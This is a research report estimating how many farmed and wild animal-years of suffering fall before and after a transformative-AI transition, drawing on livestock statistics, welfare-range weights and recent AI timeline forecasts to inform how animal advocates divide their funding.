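# How much animal suffering falls before and after an AI transition, and what that means for animal advocacy

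## What does it mean for suffering to fall before or after an AI transition?

Most animal charities work for animals that are alive now or soon will be, for example by pressing food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens or helping shrimp farms stun shrimps before slaughter. A newer line of work looks further ahead to transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change economies and societies as deeply as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Such a change could end factory farming or make it cheaper and larger, and it could also alter the lives of wild animals. A charity or donor therefore has to decide how to divide its money between helping animals today and improving how animals are treated after such a change.

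In this report, present advocacy means work meant to help animals before the transition, and shaping the transition means work meant to change how animals fare after it. The two can overlap, since a campaign for hens may also change attitudes in ways that last beyond the transition. The case for each depends partly on how much animal suffering falls before and after the transition. Present advocacy looks hard to beat if nearly all the suffering still to come falls within the next decade or two, but if nearly all of it comes later, even a small chance of improving the later world may be worth more than a sure gain now.

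### Where the question came from

Advocates began to write about this choice only recently. In *What could AI mean for animals?*, a newsletter on farm animal welfare, Lewis Bollard (2023) was pessimistic about the near term because he saw many more AI tools for raising output than for monitoring animal welfare. One Microsoft system, for example, helped a shrimp producer get 50% more from each acre, presumably by crowding the shrimps. He was a little more hopeful about the longer run, mainly because AI might design meat substitutes that outcompete meat. He did not count the animals affected in either period.

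The prospect of powerful AI has also led some advocates to set nearer goals. The post *How should we adapt animal advocacy to near-term AGI?* says its writer had been working with the implicit goal of helping to end factory farming by 2100. Given a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match or outdo people at all cognitive tasks) within five to ten years, the writer proposed a nearer goal, tied to the values of advanced AI and of the people who control it.

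Anima International, an animal protection organisation that runs cage-free and other campaigns in Poland, then asked Ben West to advise advocates on the matter, and Lizka Vaintrob joined him on personal time. *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* (Vaintrob and West, 2025) came out in July 2025. They spent about three days on it, mostly think about AI rather than animals, and described it as research notes with rough takes. Its most useful contribution is to sort strategies by the kind of world they aim at. In the "normal(ish)" era, advocates can mostly picture today's world, adjusted for trends they can already see. In the "transformed" era, AI or something else has upended almost everything, and advocates' current methods may no longer work. For example, a pledge by McDonald's to buy cage-free eggs makes sense in the normal(ish) era, but in the transformed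 era there may be no McDonald's, and perhaps no eggs or cages. Vaintrob and West advised charities to heavily discount work that takes many years to help an animal, and they doubted most of the projects that others had proposed for the transformed era.

Jamie Harris (2025) published *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* in August as a wake-up call. He thought transformative AI could arrive by 2030 or so and set out several responses. One was to seek results very quickly, as the Shrimp Welfare Project does when it helps shrimp farmers adopt more humane slaughter. The others looked further ahead: predict what AI will change and prepare for it, increase the concern that AI systems or their controllers show for animals, build up skills and reserves, or move into AI welfare or AI safety. Harris left open which is best, though he called carrying on as before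 quite clearly wrong. He was personally least optimistic about seeking quick results, because it might lower the chance that factory farming is nearly gone by the time transformative AI arrives. If the state of farming before the transition affects what happens afterward, as this worry implies, the two periods can't be cleanly separated.

### Where the line runs

Dividing suffering into before and after takes a dividing line, and the usual definition of transformative AI does not quite supply one. The term owes its currency to Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, which has since become Coefficient Giving. His short definition is the comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Because that leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed test, which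 AI can pass in any of these ways:

- It could do, without human help, all the work of the scientists who develop a technology that drives a transition on that scale.
- It could do, at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for instance as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

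AI can meet the test without being conscious or having human-level skill at everything, but the test is vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which compares definitions, objects that it is far from obvious what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would look like. Luke Muehlhauser acknowledges in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encounter the short definition misunderstand it.

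Karnofsky's conditions are also hard to apply to animals, because each concerns technology, jobs or human power. A broiler shed could run exactly as before on the day that AI met one of them. Suppose a laboratory builds a system that can do all the work of a food scientist, and cheap meat grown from cells reaches the shops ten years later. For chickens, those ten years fall before the transition. The transition therefore means the period in which transformative AI changes the factors that determine how animals live, such as the price of feed, the law, what people eat and how they use land. Its date is when those factors change, even if a company has announced the technology earlier.

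A single date is still a simplification. Vaintrob and West expect the change to be gradual, and they allow that agriculture may shift faster or slower than the rest of the economy. They also allow for an in-between world in which AI matters about as much as the internet did. Farmed and wild animals might well have different transition dates. The simplification has a limited effect on a count, because moving the date by ten years moves ten years of animal lives from one period to the other, and readers can redo the sum with a different date.

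### Counting lives in years

Animal-years are a better measure of suffering in animal farming than the number of animals killed per year, the figure people usually quote, because they account for how long animals live. An animal-year is one animal alive for one year. A standing population, meaning the number of animals alive at one moment, of one million gives one million animal-years each year, however many individuals pass through it.

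Counting animals killed and counting animal-years lived can give very different results, as chickens show. *Survey of Flemish Poultry Farmers* (Delanglez, Watteyn and colleagues, 2024) found that in Flanders the average slaughter age is 38 days for broilers, which are raised for meat, and 85 weeks for brown laying hens. One million broilers killed at 38 days have lived about 104,000 animal-years in total (one million times 38/365), while one million hens killed at 85 weeks have lived about 1.63 million, nearly sixteen times as many. The paper's ages for the EU as a whole are six to seven weeks for fast-growing broilers and 65 to 100 weeks for hens, which put the ratio between nine and seventeen.

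In a population of steady size, the number of animals alive at any time equals the number that die each year multiplied by the average lifespan in years. Slaughter can therefore fall while the number of animals alive stays the same. According to *Extending laying hens' productive lifespan by molting*, hens' laying life ended at around 70 to 75 weeks in past decades, and breeding companies now target 90 to 100 weeks. A farm that keeps the same number of hens but replaces them at 100 weeks instead of 75 sends a quarter fewer to slaughter each year, and the older hens may be in worse health.

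Animal-years are an imperfect measure too, because they miss harm concentrated in a single event. One animal-year of broiler life covers nearly ten short lives, and so nearly ten rounds of catching, crating, transport and slaughter. One animal-year of hen life includes about 0.6 of a round. The difference matters because catchers held the birds upside down on every farm but one in the Flemish survey, and rough handling at this stage breaks bones. For a reform that changes only the last minutes of life, such as stunning shrimps, the number killed is the right count.

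Advocates already use the unit to judge their work. Rethink Priorities' *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar* estimates the reach of the cage and broiler welfare commitments that charities won from companies between 2005 and 2018. The range in the title is a subjective 90% interval. A hen that leaves a cage for a barn still suffers, so a year affected is worth some fraction of a year of suffering prevented.

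### The interim share

Call the amount of animal suffering between now and the transition B, for before, and everything after the transition A. B is the interim amount. The interim share is then

interim share = B / (B + A)

Neither B nor A includes past suffering, since nobody can change it. Both can be measured in animal-years, which are easier to count, or in suffering, which requires judging how bad each kind of year is. In the simplest case, the standing population stays constant at N, the transition is T years away, and B is N times T animal-years. Adding wild fish or insects to an estimate of farmed animals can greatly change the share that falls before the transition, because wild animals are far more numerous and their prospects after it may differ.

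Suffering before the transition (B) is easier to estimate than suffering after it (A), which accounts for almost all the uncertainty in the interim share. In an invented example, one million animals live in bad conditions for the 15 years before a transition. If the same number live in those conditions for 85 years after it, the interim share is 15%. If the conditions last for 1,500 years after it, the share drops to about 1%. If the transition ends the suffering at once, the share is 100%, even though the amount of suffering before the transition is the same in all three cases. A high interim share can therefore be very good news, because it can mean that little suffering follows the transition.

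Uncertainty about A also makes it easy to average the wrong thing. Economists and charity evaluators handle uncertain outcomes by calculating expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose there is an even chance that A is zero and an even chance that it is 99 times B. B's share of the total is 100% in the first case and 1% in the second, which averages to about 50%. The expected size of A is 49.5 times B, so B is about 2% of the expected total. Both figures are correct, but the 2% is the relevant one for a donor who wants to reduce expected total suffering, because it compares expected amounts of suffering instead of averaging the possible shares. Confusing the two can make the interim look twenty-five times more or less important than it is.

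### Size, reach and the next dollar

Knowing the interim share exactly would not settle where to send money. The interim period's share of all suffering differs from its share of the suffering that anyone can influence, and neither share measures how much good the next dollar would do.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 units of animal suffering lie ahead, 100 before the transition and 900 after it, so the interim share is 10%. Suppose the best possible campaigns could prevent 20 of the earlier units but only 9 of the later ones, because very little of what people do now carries across the transition. Of the 29 preventable units, 20 (69%) fall before the transition. Now suppose a donor has another million dollars to give. Cage-free campaigns already have funders, who have taken the best opportunities, so another million would prevent 0.02 units. Hardly anyone has funded work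 on the later period, so the same million there would prevent an expected 0.05. A donor who looked only at the 10% would fund the later period, and one who looked only at the 69% would fund cage-free campaigns. The extra million would prevent more in the later period, but this is because that work has had little funding, regardless of the 10%.

Much of the disagreement among advocates concerns the middle quantity, reach. Vaintrob and West give weight to work on the transformed era only when someone can state a concrete reason why its effects should carry over, since without one they think the work is about as likely to do harm as good. They therefore reject the argument that the world after the transition may contain so many animals that even a tiny chance of helping them outweighs certain gains today. Reach also depends on time. In *Sentient Welfare Across Three Futures* (2026), Michael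 Dickens lists traditional animal advocacy among the slow kinds of work that make sense if superintelligent AI is a long way off.

Any estimate of what a dollar does should also compare what happens with the work to what would have happened without it. If a supermarket would have dropped caged eggs in 2032 anyway, a campaign that gets it to do so in 2028 gains four years for hens, however long the pledge lasts. Similarly, work to make AI systems considerate of animals achieves nothing for animals after the transition if those systems would have been considerate anyway.

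Dickens (2026), in *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general*, builds that condition into a model that separates progress on a problem from the benefit of solving it. The model compares spending on AI alignment, the problem of getting a superintelligent AI to pursue any chosen goal without catastrophe, with spending on making an aligned AI good for animals. He had argued earlier that if an AI aligned to humans has a 20% chance of turning out badly for animals, and work on that risk receives much less than 20% as much money as AI safety, an extra dollar does more good when spent on that risk. This assumes that each extra dollar does less good as a field gets more funding. Dickens then points out that a dollar may buy a lot of progress on a problem that hardly matters, so progress per dollar has to be multiplied by the value of solving each problem. For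 animals, that value depends on how many there will be and how they will live.

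## How many animals are alive in farms and in the wild, and how fast are the numbers changing?

Farms hold around 450 billion animals at any moment, about half of them shrimps. Wild vertebrates outnumber farmed animals by several thousand to one, and all wild animals, including microscopic worms, outnumber them by about a billion to one. The number of farmed animals is still rising, though more slowly than ten years ago, and chickens and shrimps account for much of the growth.

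### Chickens, pigs and cattle

The Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) compiles the standard world statistics on livestock. It reports both the number of animals slaughtered in a year and "stocks", the number alive at one count. According to FAO's definition, as reproduced by Our World in Data, stocks include animals kept for breeding or for pulling loads, and if a country makes several counts in a year, FAO uses the one nearest the start of January. Stock figures can therefore miss increases in herd size at other times of year.

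Published figures for living chickens differ by more than the total number of pigs, cattle, sheep and goats in the world. Faunalytics' *How Many Shrimps Are Killed For Food?*, a summary of research by the think tank Rethink Priorities, gives 33.1 billion. StudyIQ, an exam-preparation site that shows no method, gives 25 to 26 billion for 2025. The midpoint, about 29 billion, is a reasonable working figure. StudyIQ is a weak source, but its other figures are close to what FAO has recorded for years: about 1.0 billion pigs, 1.55 billion cattle and buffalo, and 2.0 billion sheep and goats.

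Slaughter statistics are more reliable. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which draws on FAO data, reports that people slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals in 2024. Ducks made up 4.2 billion, more than pigs, sheep and cattle combined. Subtracting ducks, geese, turkeys and mammals leaves a little under 80 billion chickens, compared with roughly 1.5 billion pigs and 0.3 billion cattle. More than 250 chickens are slaughtered for every cow, but only about 19 are alive for each living cow or buffalo, because chickens have much shorter lives.

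### Fish, shrimps and insects

FAO records farmed fish in tonnes, so researchers estimate the number of fish by dividing each species' tonnage by a likely weight at slaughter. The ranges are wide because those weights are uncertain. The main peer-reviewed source is *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* (Mood, Lara and colleagues, 2023). Compassion in World Farming's *New study shows huge increase in global farmed fish numbers* (2023) reports the study's finding that the number killed rose from 61 billion in 2007 to 124 billion in 2019. Fishcount's *Numbers of farmed fish slaughtered each year* rounds the 2019 figure to 120 billion (range 78 to 170 billion) and estimates 130 billion for 2022 (range 86 to 180 billion). The most numerous species include the pond loach, Nile tilapia and common carp.

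These figures are annual deaths, so the number alive at any time is roughly that figure multiplied by the average lifespan in years. Tilapia usually reach market size in well under a year, while carp and salmon often take longer. If the average is nine months, 130 billion fish killed a year means about 98 billion alive (130 × 0.75), and Fishcount's range becomes 65 to 135 billion. Faunalytics gives a similar figure of 102.8 billion. Each extra month of assumed lifespan adds about 11 billion fish.

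This conversion leaves out animals that die early, a serious omission for shrimps. Rethink Priorities' *Strategies for helping farmed shrimp* estimates that about half of all farmed shrimps die before slaughter. The organisation also estimates that 440 billion farmed shrimps are killed each year and 230 billion are alive at any time. Dividing the second number by the first gives about half a year of shrimp life for each shrimp slaughtered, which is longer than most farmed shrimps take to reach slaughter size. The early deaths can explain the difference. If as many shrimps die early as reach slaughter, and those that die early live 40% as long on average, the two estimates fit a slaughter age of about four and a half months.

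Fishcount's *Wild caught shrimp numbers* puts the yearly catch of wild shrimps at about 25 trillion, of which 19 trillion are Akiami paste shrimp (range 4.1 to 55 trillion). In 2020, farms produced more than twice the tonnage of shrimps that fishing did, but fishing caught around 50 times as many individuals. The average wild-caught shrimp weighed about an eighth of a gram, and the average farmed one about 16 grams. Wild-caught shrimps live in the wild until they are caught, so they don't add to the number of animals alive on farms.

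Faunalytics estimates the number of farmed insects at 85 billion. Abraham Rowe, who studied the industry for Rethink Priorities in 2020, estimated that farms raise 1 to 1.2 trillion insects a year for food and feed, with 79 to 94 billion alive at any time. Far fewer are alive at once than are raised in a year because each lives only about a month. Despite the narrow range, this is the least certain of the figures for farmed animals, because governments collect no regular statistics on the industry.

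### How fast the farmed numbers are growing

The most useful projections come from the Agricultural Outlook, which FAO publishes each year with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The 2026 edition runs to 2035 and compares that year with the average for 2023 to 2025. It describes how present trends would continue if policies didn't change and animal diseases stayed at normal levels.

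The OECD Outlook's chapter *Meat* projects that world meat consumption will rise 12% by 2035. Poultry will rise 20% and supply about two-thirds of the added meat, while beef will rise 8% and pig meat 4%. Chicken is cheap to produce, farms can expand flocks quickly, and the OECD expects the real price of poultry to fall by around a fifth. Asia will account for more than half of the added production, and Africa's consumption will grow by about 32%, mostly because of population growth.

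Meat output in tonnes is growing faster than the number of animals slaughtered because animals are getting heavier. According to the OECD, heavier carcasses account for 10% of the growth in output for poultry, 28% for pigs and 3% for cattle. Without this effect, the number slaughtered grows over roughly eleven years by about 18% for poultry, 3% for pigs and 8% for cattle, or 1.5%, 0.3% and 0.7% a year.

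The number of animals alive at any one time may grow more slowly still, since farmers also get more output from each animal. The OECD (2025), presenting the previous edition, projected that output of meat, dairy products and eggs would rise by 17% by 2034, while the number of cattle, sheep, pigs and poultry would rise by 7%, or about 0.7% a year. OECD and FAO's *Agricultural and food markets*, the overview chapter of the new edition, again projects that output will grow faster than herd sizes. For chickens, 1% a year is a reasonable middle estimate between 0.7% and 1.5%.

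Recent growth has been a little faster. Slaughter of land animals rose by 1.85% between 2023 and 2024, more than twice as fast as the human population. FAO's *Agricultural production statistics 2010–2024* (2025) shows that meat output also rose by about 1.9% that year, up 7 million tonnes to 374 million. 3tres3's *Global pork production and trade set for modest growth in 2026* (2026) reports that FAO expects growth of only 1.0% in 2026. Disease can interrupt the trend. When African swine fever spread through Asia in 2018 and 2019, farmers culled so many pigs that world slaughter fell visibly for two years.

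Fish farming is slowing more sharply. OECD's *Fish and other aquatic products for human consumption* projects growth of 18% by 2035, after 51% in the decade before, a drop from about 4.2% a year to 1.5%. The OECD attributes this to stricter environmental rules and a shortage of good sites. Growth has not yet fallen that far, as FAO estimated about 2.9% for 2024 and forecast 2.7% for 2025.

These tonnages include molluscs such as oysters and mussels, which will make up 19% of the total by 2035 and which most counts of animal suffering leave out. Shrimps and prawns, at 10%, matter more for the count because they are small. The OECD expects their share to rise slightly, so they should grow somewhat faster than aquaculture as a whole. The previous Outlook projected 38% growth for shrimps by 2034, about 3% a year, according to Eurofish's *Global fish consumption set to rise to 21.8 kg per capita*.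 A working rate of 2% a year is between that and the new average for all species.

There is no reliable growth rate for the number of farmed insects. The Dutch bank Rabobank forecast in 2021 that demand for insect protein could rise from about 10,000 tonnes to half a million tonnes by 2030, but the French insect farmer Ÿnsect, one of the best-funded firms in the industry, has since gone bankrupt. The number of farmed insects could grow many times over before the transition, or hardly at all.

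### Wild vertebrates

Nobody can count the world's wild animals directly, so biologists measure density in sampled places and extrapolate to similar habitats. Estimates for the same group can differ several-fold.

Birds are the best studied. *Global abundance estimates for 9,700 bird species* (Callaghan, Nakagawa and Cornwell, 2021) combined professional surveys with millions of sightings by amateur birdwatchers to estimate that there are about 50 billion wild birds. An earlier estimate, cited in Brian Tomasik's compilation *How Many Wild Animals Are There?*, was 200 to 400 billion. Even 50 billion is more than the number of chickens alive at any one time.

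There are probably on the order of a hundred billion wild mammals, mostly bats and rodents. Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023) estimated in *The global biomass of wild mammals* that wild land mammals weigh about 20 million tonnes, against about 630 million tonnes for livestock. Biomass shows how far people have taken over the land, but it is a poor guide to how many individuals can suffer.

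Most vertebrates are fish. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that there are about 10¹⁵ (a thousand trillion) fish, most of them small and living in deep water that nets rarely reach. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually* (Mood and Brooke, 2024) covers 2000 to 2019, and Fishcount gives its result as 1.1 to 2.2 trillion fish a year, or 0.1% to 0.2% of Bar-On's total.

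### Insects and soil animals

Tomasik's compilation gives a range of roughly 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ insects. Newer work on particular groups supports the lower end. Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues (2022) estimated that there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ants in *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth*. Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023) estimated that there are about 10¹⁹ arthropods (animals with jointed legs and an outer skeleton) in the soil in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*. About 95% of these are mites and springtails, which are not insects, leaving about 5 × 10¹⁷ others, including ants, termites and beetle larvae.

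Nematodes, microscopic worms with a few hundred nerve cells, are far more numerous. Van den Hoogen, Geisen and colleagues estimated from more than 6,000 soil samples that 4.4 × 10²⁰ live in the top 15 centimetres of the world's soils (*Soil nematode abundance and functional group composition at a global scale*, 2019). Bar-On and colleagues estimate that the sea holds around 10²⁰ arthropods, mostly small crustaceans such as copepods.

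### Whether wild numbers are falling

WWF's *Living Planet Report 2024* found that monitored populations of wild vertebrates had shrunk by 73% on average between 1970 and 2020. This figure averages the percentage change in each population, so it doesn't mean that 73% of wild animals have vanished, as many people assume. A frog population that drops from 100 to 10 lowers the average about as much as a fish population that drops from a billion to 100 million. *Clustered versus catastrophic global vertebrate declines* (Leung, Hargreaves and colleagues, 2020) found that removing the fewer than 3% of populations with the most extreme losses turned the average trend slightly upward.

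Counts of individuals give better evidence for this purpose, though they cover fewer places. *Decline of the North American avifauna* (Rosenberg, Dokter et al., 2019) found that North America had lost nearly 3 billion birds since 1970, or 29%, which is about 0.7% a year. No comparable figure exists for the world's birds or fish.

The evidence on insects is more disputed. Hallmann, Sorg and colleagues (2017) weighed the flying insects caught in traps in 63 German nature reserves and found that the weight had fallen by more than 75% over 27 years. Van Klink, Bowler and colleagues (2020) pooled 166 long-running surveys and found a much smaller decline on land, about 9% a decade, and an increase of about 11% a decade in fresh water. Most of the surveys came from Europe and North America, so they provide little information about the tropics, where most insect species live. For soil nematodes,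 there is one estimate of the world population and no estimate of how it is changing.

### Which animals count, and how much

The total depends almost entirely on which groups of animals it includes. The table below adds one group at a time, using the working figures above. All the wild animal figures are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Animals included | Alive on farms | Alive in the wild |
|---|---|---|
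| Vertebrates only | about 137 billion | about 10¹⁵ |
| Plus crustaceans | about 367 billion | about 10²⁰ |
| Plus insects | about 452 billion | about 10²⁰ |
| Plus soil nematodes | about 452 billion | about 5 × 10²⁰ |

The farmed total roughly triples between the first row and the last, while the wild total grows about 500,000-fold. Adding insects barely changes the wild total because the copepods already counted far outnumber them. Counting copepods or nematodes at full weight makes the number of farmed animals negligible by comparison.

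Few people give a shrimp the same weight as a pig, so researchers have tried to set weights for different species. The best-known weights come from a Rethink Priorities project led by Bob Fischer and published in 2023. It estimated each species' welfare range, the difference between the best and worst states an animal can experience, relative to a human's. The team listed about 90 traits that might bear on the capacity for welfare, such as learning from pain or showing anxiety-like behaviour, and checked the evidence for each in eleven species. They used several models to turn the results into scores, combined the models, and multiplied by the probability that the species is sentient. The median estimates were 0.515 for pigs, 0.332 for chickens, 0.089 for carp, 0.056 for salmon, 0.031 for shrimps and 0.013 for black soldier flies.

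These weights greatly narrow the gaps between the farmed populations. Living chickens count as much as 9.6 billion humans, fish 9.2 billion at the carp weight, shrimps 7.1 billion, insects 1.1 billion and pigs 0.5 billion. Shrimps outnumber chickens eight to one, but their weighted total is lower. The weights make much less difference to the comparison with wild animals. A billion billion wild insects at 0.013 each would still have a weighted total nearly half a million times that of all these farmed animals.

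Much of the method's evidence concerns learning and behaviour, which may be better evidence of intelligence than of how intensely an animal feels, and a simple animal might feel pain as sharply as a clever one. The estimates also assume that welfare consists of pleasure and pain and that equal amounts matter equally in any species. Some critics prefer to weight animals by their number of neurons. A chicken has about 220 million and a human 86 billion, which would give the chicken a weight near 1/400 instead of 1/3. The team's own intervals are also wide, running from 0.002 to 0.869 for chickens and from zero to more than one for shrimp.

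A welfare range also measures only what an animal could feel. A hen in a barn and a hen in a battery cage have the same range, and how much each suffers depends on where its welfare falls within that range. There is broad agreement that farmed animals often live in poor conditions, but whether wild animals' welfare is positive or negative overall is disputed.

### Are wild lives bad on balance?

The pessimistic view of wild animals' lives starts from how they breed. A cod can lay millions of eggs in a season, but in a stable population only two of a pair's offspring, on average, live to breed. The others die young, and many of them starve or are eaten. If most of them can feel, and they suffer more in dying than they enjoy in their short lives, then most wild lives are bad. Insects and many small fish breed in much the same way, and they are the most numerous animals, so the conclusion would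 apply to nearly all wild animals.

Yew-Kwang Ng's *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995) presented a formal evolutionary model that seemed to show that suffering exceeds enjoyment among animals. *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (2019), by Zach Groff and Ng, reported an error in that model. The corrected model does not settle which is greater.

The breeding argument doesn't depend on Ng's model, but it has other weaknesses. Many of the young die as eggs or newly hatched larvae, perhaps before they can feel anything. Heather Browning and Walter Veit argue in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare* (2023) that pessimists focus on death and neglect the ordinary hours animals spend feeding, resting, playing and exploring. Cod that die as larvae within days make up nearly all the lives counted, but adults make up a larger share of animal-years because they live much longer. Anyone who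 thinks the moment of death is the worst part will think animal-years understate the suffering in nature.

No field study has established the balance of good and bad experiences across a whole wild population. Biologists mostly study stress hormones, injuries and survival instead. Reasonable estimates of net suffering in the wild therefore range from enormous to negative, where negative means that good experiences outweigh bad ones. Whether good or bad experiences predominate matters more than any uncertainty about how many wild animals there are.

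### How farming changes wild numbers

Farming also changes the number of wild animals, mainly by taking land. Poore and Nemecek (2018) calculated in *Reducing food's environmental impacts through producers and consumers* that a world without animal products would need about 3.1 billion hectares (76%) less farmland. Most of that land is pasture, and much of it would return to forest, scrub or wild grassland.

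That could raise or lower the number of wild animals, depending on the species and the place. Clearing rainforest for cattle removes a dense community of insects and vertebrates. On natural grassland, cattle eat plants that would otherwise feed wild herbivores and insects, so Tomasik has argued that some grazing may reduce the number of small wild animals. Fertiliser and irrigation can increase their number, because richer soil grows more plants and feeds more soil life.

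If nematodes were spread evenly over the world's land, the 3.1 billion hectares would hold about 10²⁰ of them. A 1% change in that number would be about 10¹⁸ animals, or about two million times the number of animals on farms. Hardly anyone gives a nematode as much moral weight as a hen, but even with a tiny weight, a diet's side effects on soil life could exceed its effects on farmed animals, and nobody knows the direction of those side effects.

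Farms are still expanding onto new land. OECD and FAO expect about 73% of the growth in crop output to 2035 to come from higher yields, 9% from growing more crops on the same fields, and the remaining 18% or so from new cropland. Feed is one reason, since the use of protein feed is expected to rise by 13.5%.

Fish farming also affects wild sea animals. Fishcount estimates from 2010 data that about half of all wild-caught fish, or 0.5 to 1.1 trillion a year, are made into fishmeal and oil. The OECD expects farmed fish and shrimps to eat 85% of the world's fishmeal by 2035, and the catch used for fishmeal and oil to grow by 6%. Raising one farmed salmon may therefore require killing many wild fish. But removing small fish also spares the plankton they eat, so the effect on the total number of sea animals is unclear.

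### Figures for the later calculations

The table below gives one working figure per group, with a range where the evidence supports one. The rates of change for farmed animals cover about the next ten years. Applying them up to a transition in 2061 would be an assumption, because no projection extends that far. A rate of zero means the group has no dependable trend.

| Group | Standing population | Range | Yearly change |
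|---|---|---|---|
| Farmed chickens | 29 billion | 25–33 billion | +1% (0.7 to 1.5%) |
| Pigs | 1.0 billion | not available | +0.3% |
| Cattle and buffalo | 1.55 billion | not available | +0.7% |
| Sheep and goats | 2.0 billion | not available | +1% |
| Farmed fish | 103 billion | 65–135 billion | +1.5% (up to 2.7%) |
| Farmed shrimps | 230 billion | not available | +2% (1.5 to 3%) |
| Farmed insects | 85 billion | 79–94 billion | 0 (could be far higher) |
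| Wild birds | 50 billion | 50–400 billion | −0.7% (North America only) |
| Wild mammals | about 100 billion | order of magnitude | 0 |
| Wild fish | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁴–10¹⁶ | 0 |
| Wild insects | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁸–10¹⁹ | −0.9% on land (disputed) |
| Marine crustaceans | 10²⁰ | order of magnitude | 0 |
| Soil nematodes | 4.4 × 10²⁰ | top 15 cm of soil only | 0 |

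## How many animal-years come before the transition under short, medium and long timelines?

Farmed land animals, fish and shrimps will live about 2 trillion animal-years before the transition if it comes in 2031, 6 trillion if it comes in 2041 and 18 trillion if it comes in 2061. Most of the difference comes from the length of the wait. Forecasters' estimates of that wait differ by decades, partly because they are forecasting different events.

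### When forecasters expect powerful AI

The earliest dates come from AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon takes over its own development. The group builds its model around the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved the median forecast of its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The median is the date by which he thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. By August the group's dates were slightly earlier again. Its modeller Brendan Halstead gave the automated coder a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, lower than his model's figures, which he thought too confident.

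The dates moved much further in November, after a report from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic and concluded that it was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that was under 4% in their most aggressive model. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best researchers working without AI. They also see a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. In their model, the automated coder arrives before either of these, so it too would come by 2027.

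Outsiders can't check much of this. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in the METR report, which a co-founder said was proprietary. The AI commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the new dates move in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little under 50%. Ramez Naam, who is more sceptical, uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks, and that the gap between forecasts and practice is widening. He uses little or no Anthropic data, because the company has released less, so he and METR may both be right about the companies they looked at.

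In late October 2026, before METR's report came out, the median forecast for the first "general AI system" was November 2030 on Metaculus, a website that pools the forecasts of anyone who signs up. The middle half of the forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036. To qualify under *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a single system must, among other things, pass a two-hour conversation test in which the judges ask difficult questions and can send images and audio. The median was April 2030 in early 2025, so it has moved seven months later, while the AI Futures dates have moved earlier.

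Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave much later dates. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In April and May 2026, the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median year for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, was 2047.

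The research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers in late 2023, three years ago. It asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. When the question was about machines being able to take over every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. The change in wording moved the forecast by 69 years, although the two questions describe nearly the same world.

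### Why the dates can't simply be compared

A system that writes code better than engineers could exist years before one that does every office job, and robots that can do farm work might take longer still. Zvi lists several events that people mean by "timelines", including the existence of a system with particular abilities, AI taking over AI research, and some impact on the physical world. Only the last directly affects farmed animals, and none of the forecasts above gives a date for it. AI Impacts, for example, told its respondents to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

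The forecasts also rest on different conditions. AI Futures Project assumes that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, while its own members are calling for a pause, and a pause would make their dates too early. The expert panel's 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance of that gives about a 40% chance by 2050, and the chance passes 50% only in the late 2050s. (This is a rough calculation, since it combines the medians of two separate answers.)

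The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how AI would rank among technologies by 2040, on a scale where electricity is a "technology of the century" and agriculture a "technology of the millennium". This question comes closer to the definition of transformative AI because it concerns AI's effects on society. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that AI would rank with agriculture and an 11% chance that it would rank higher, with the rise of humans. That is a 35% chance of a change at least as large as the one agriculture brought, although the same experts' answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Many of them evidently think AI could remake society without meeting the panel's definition of AGI.

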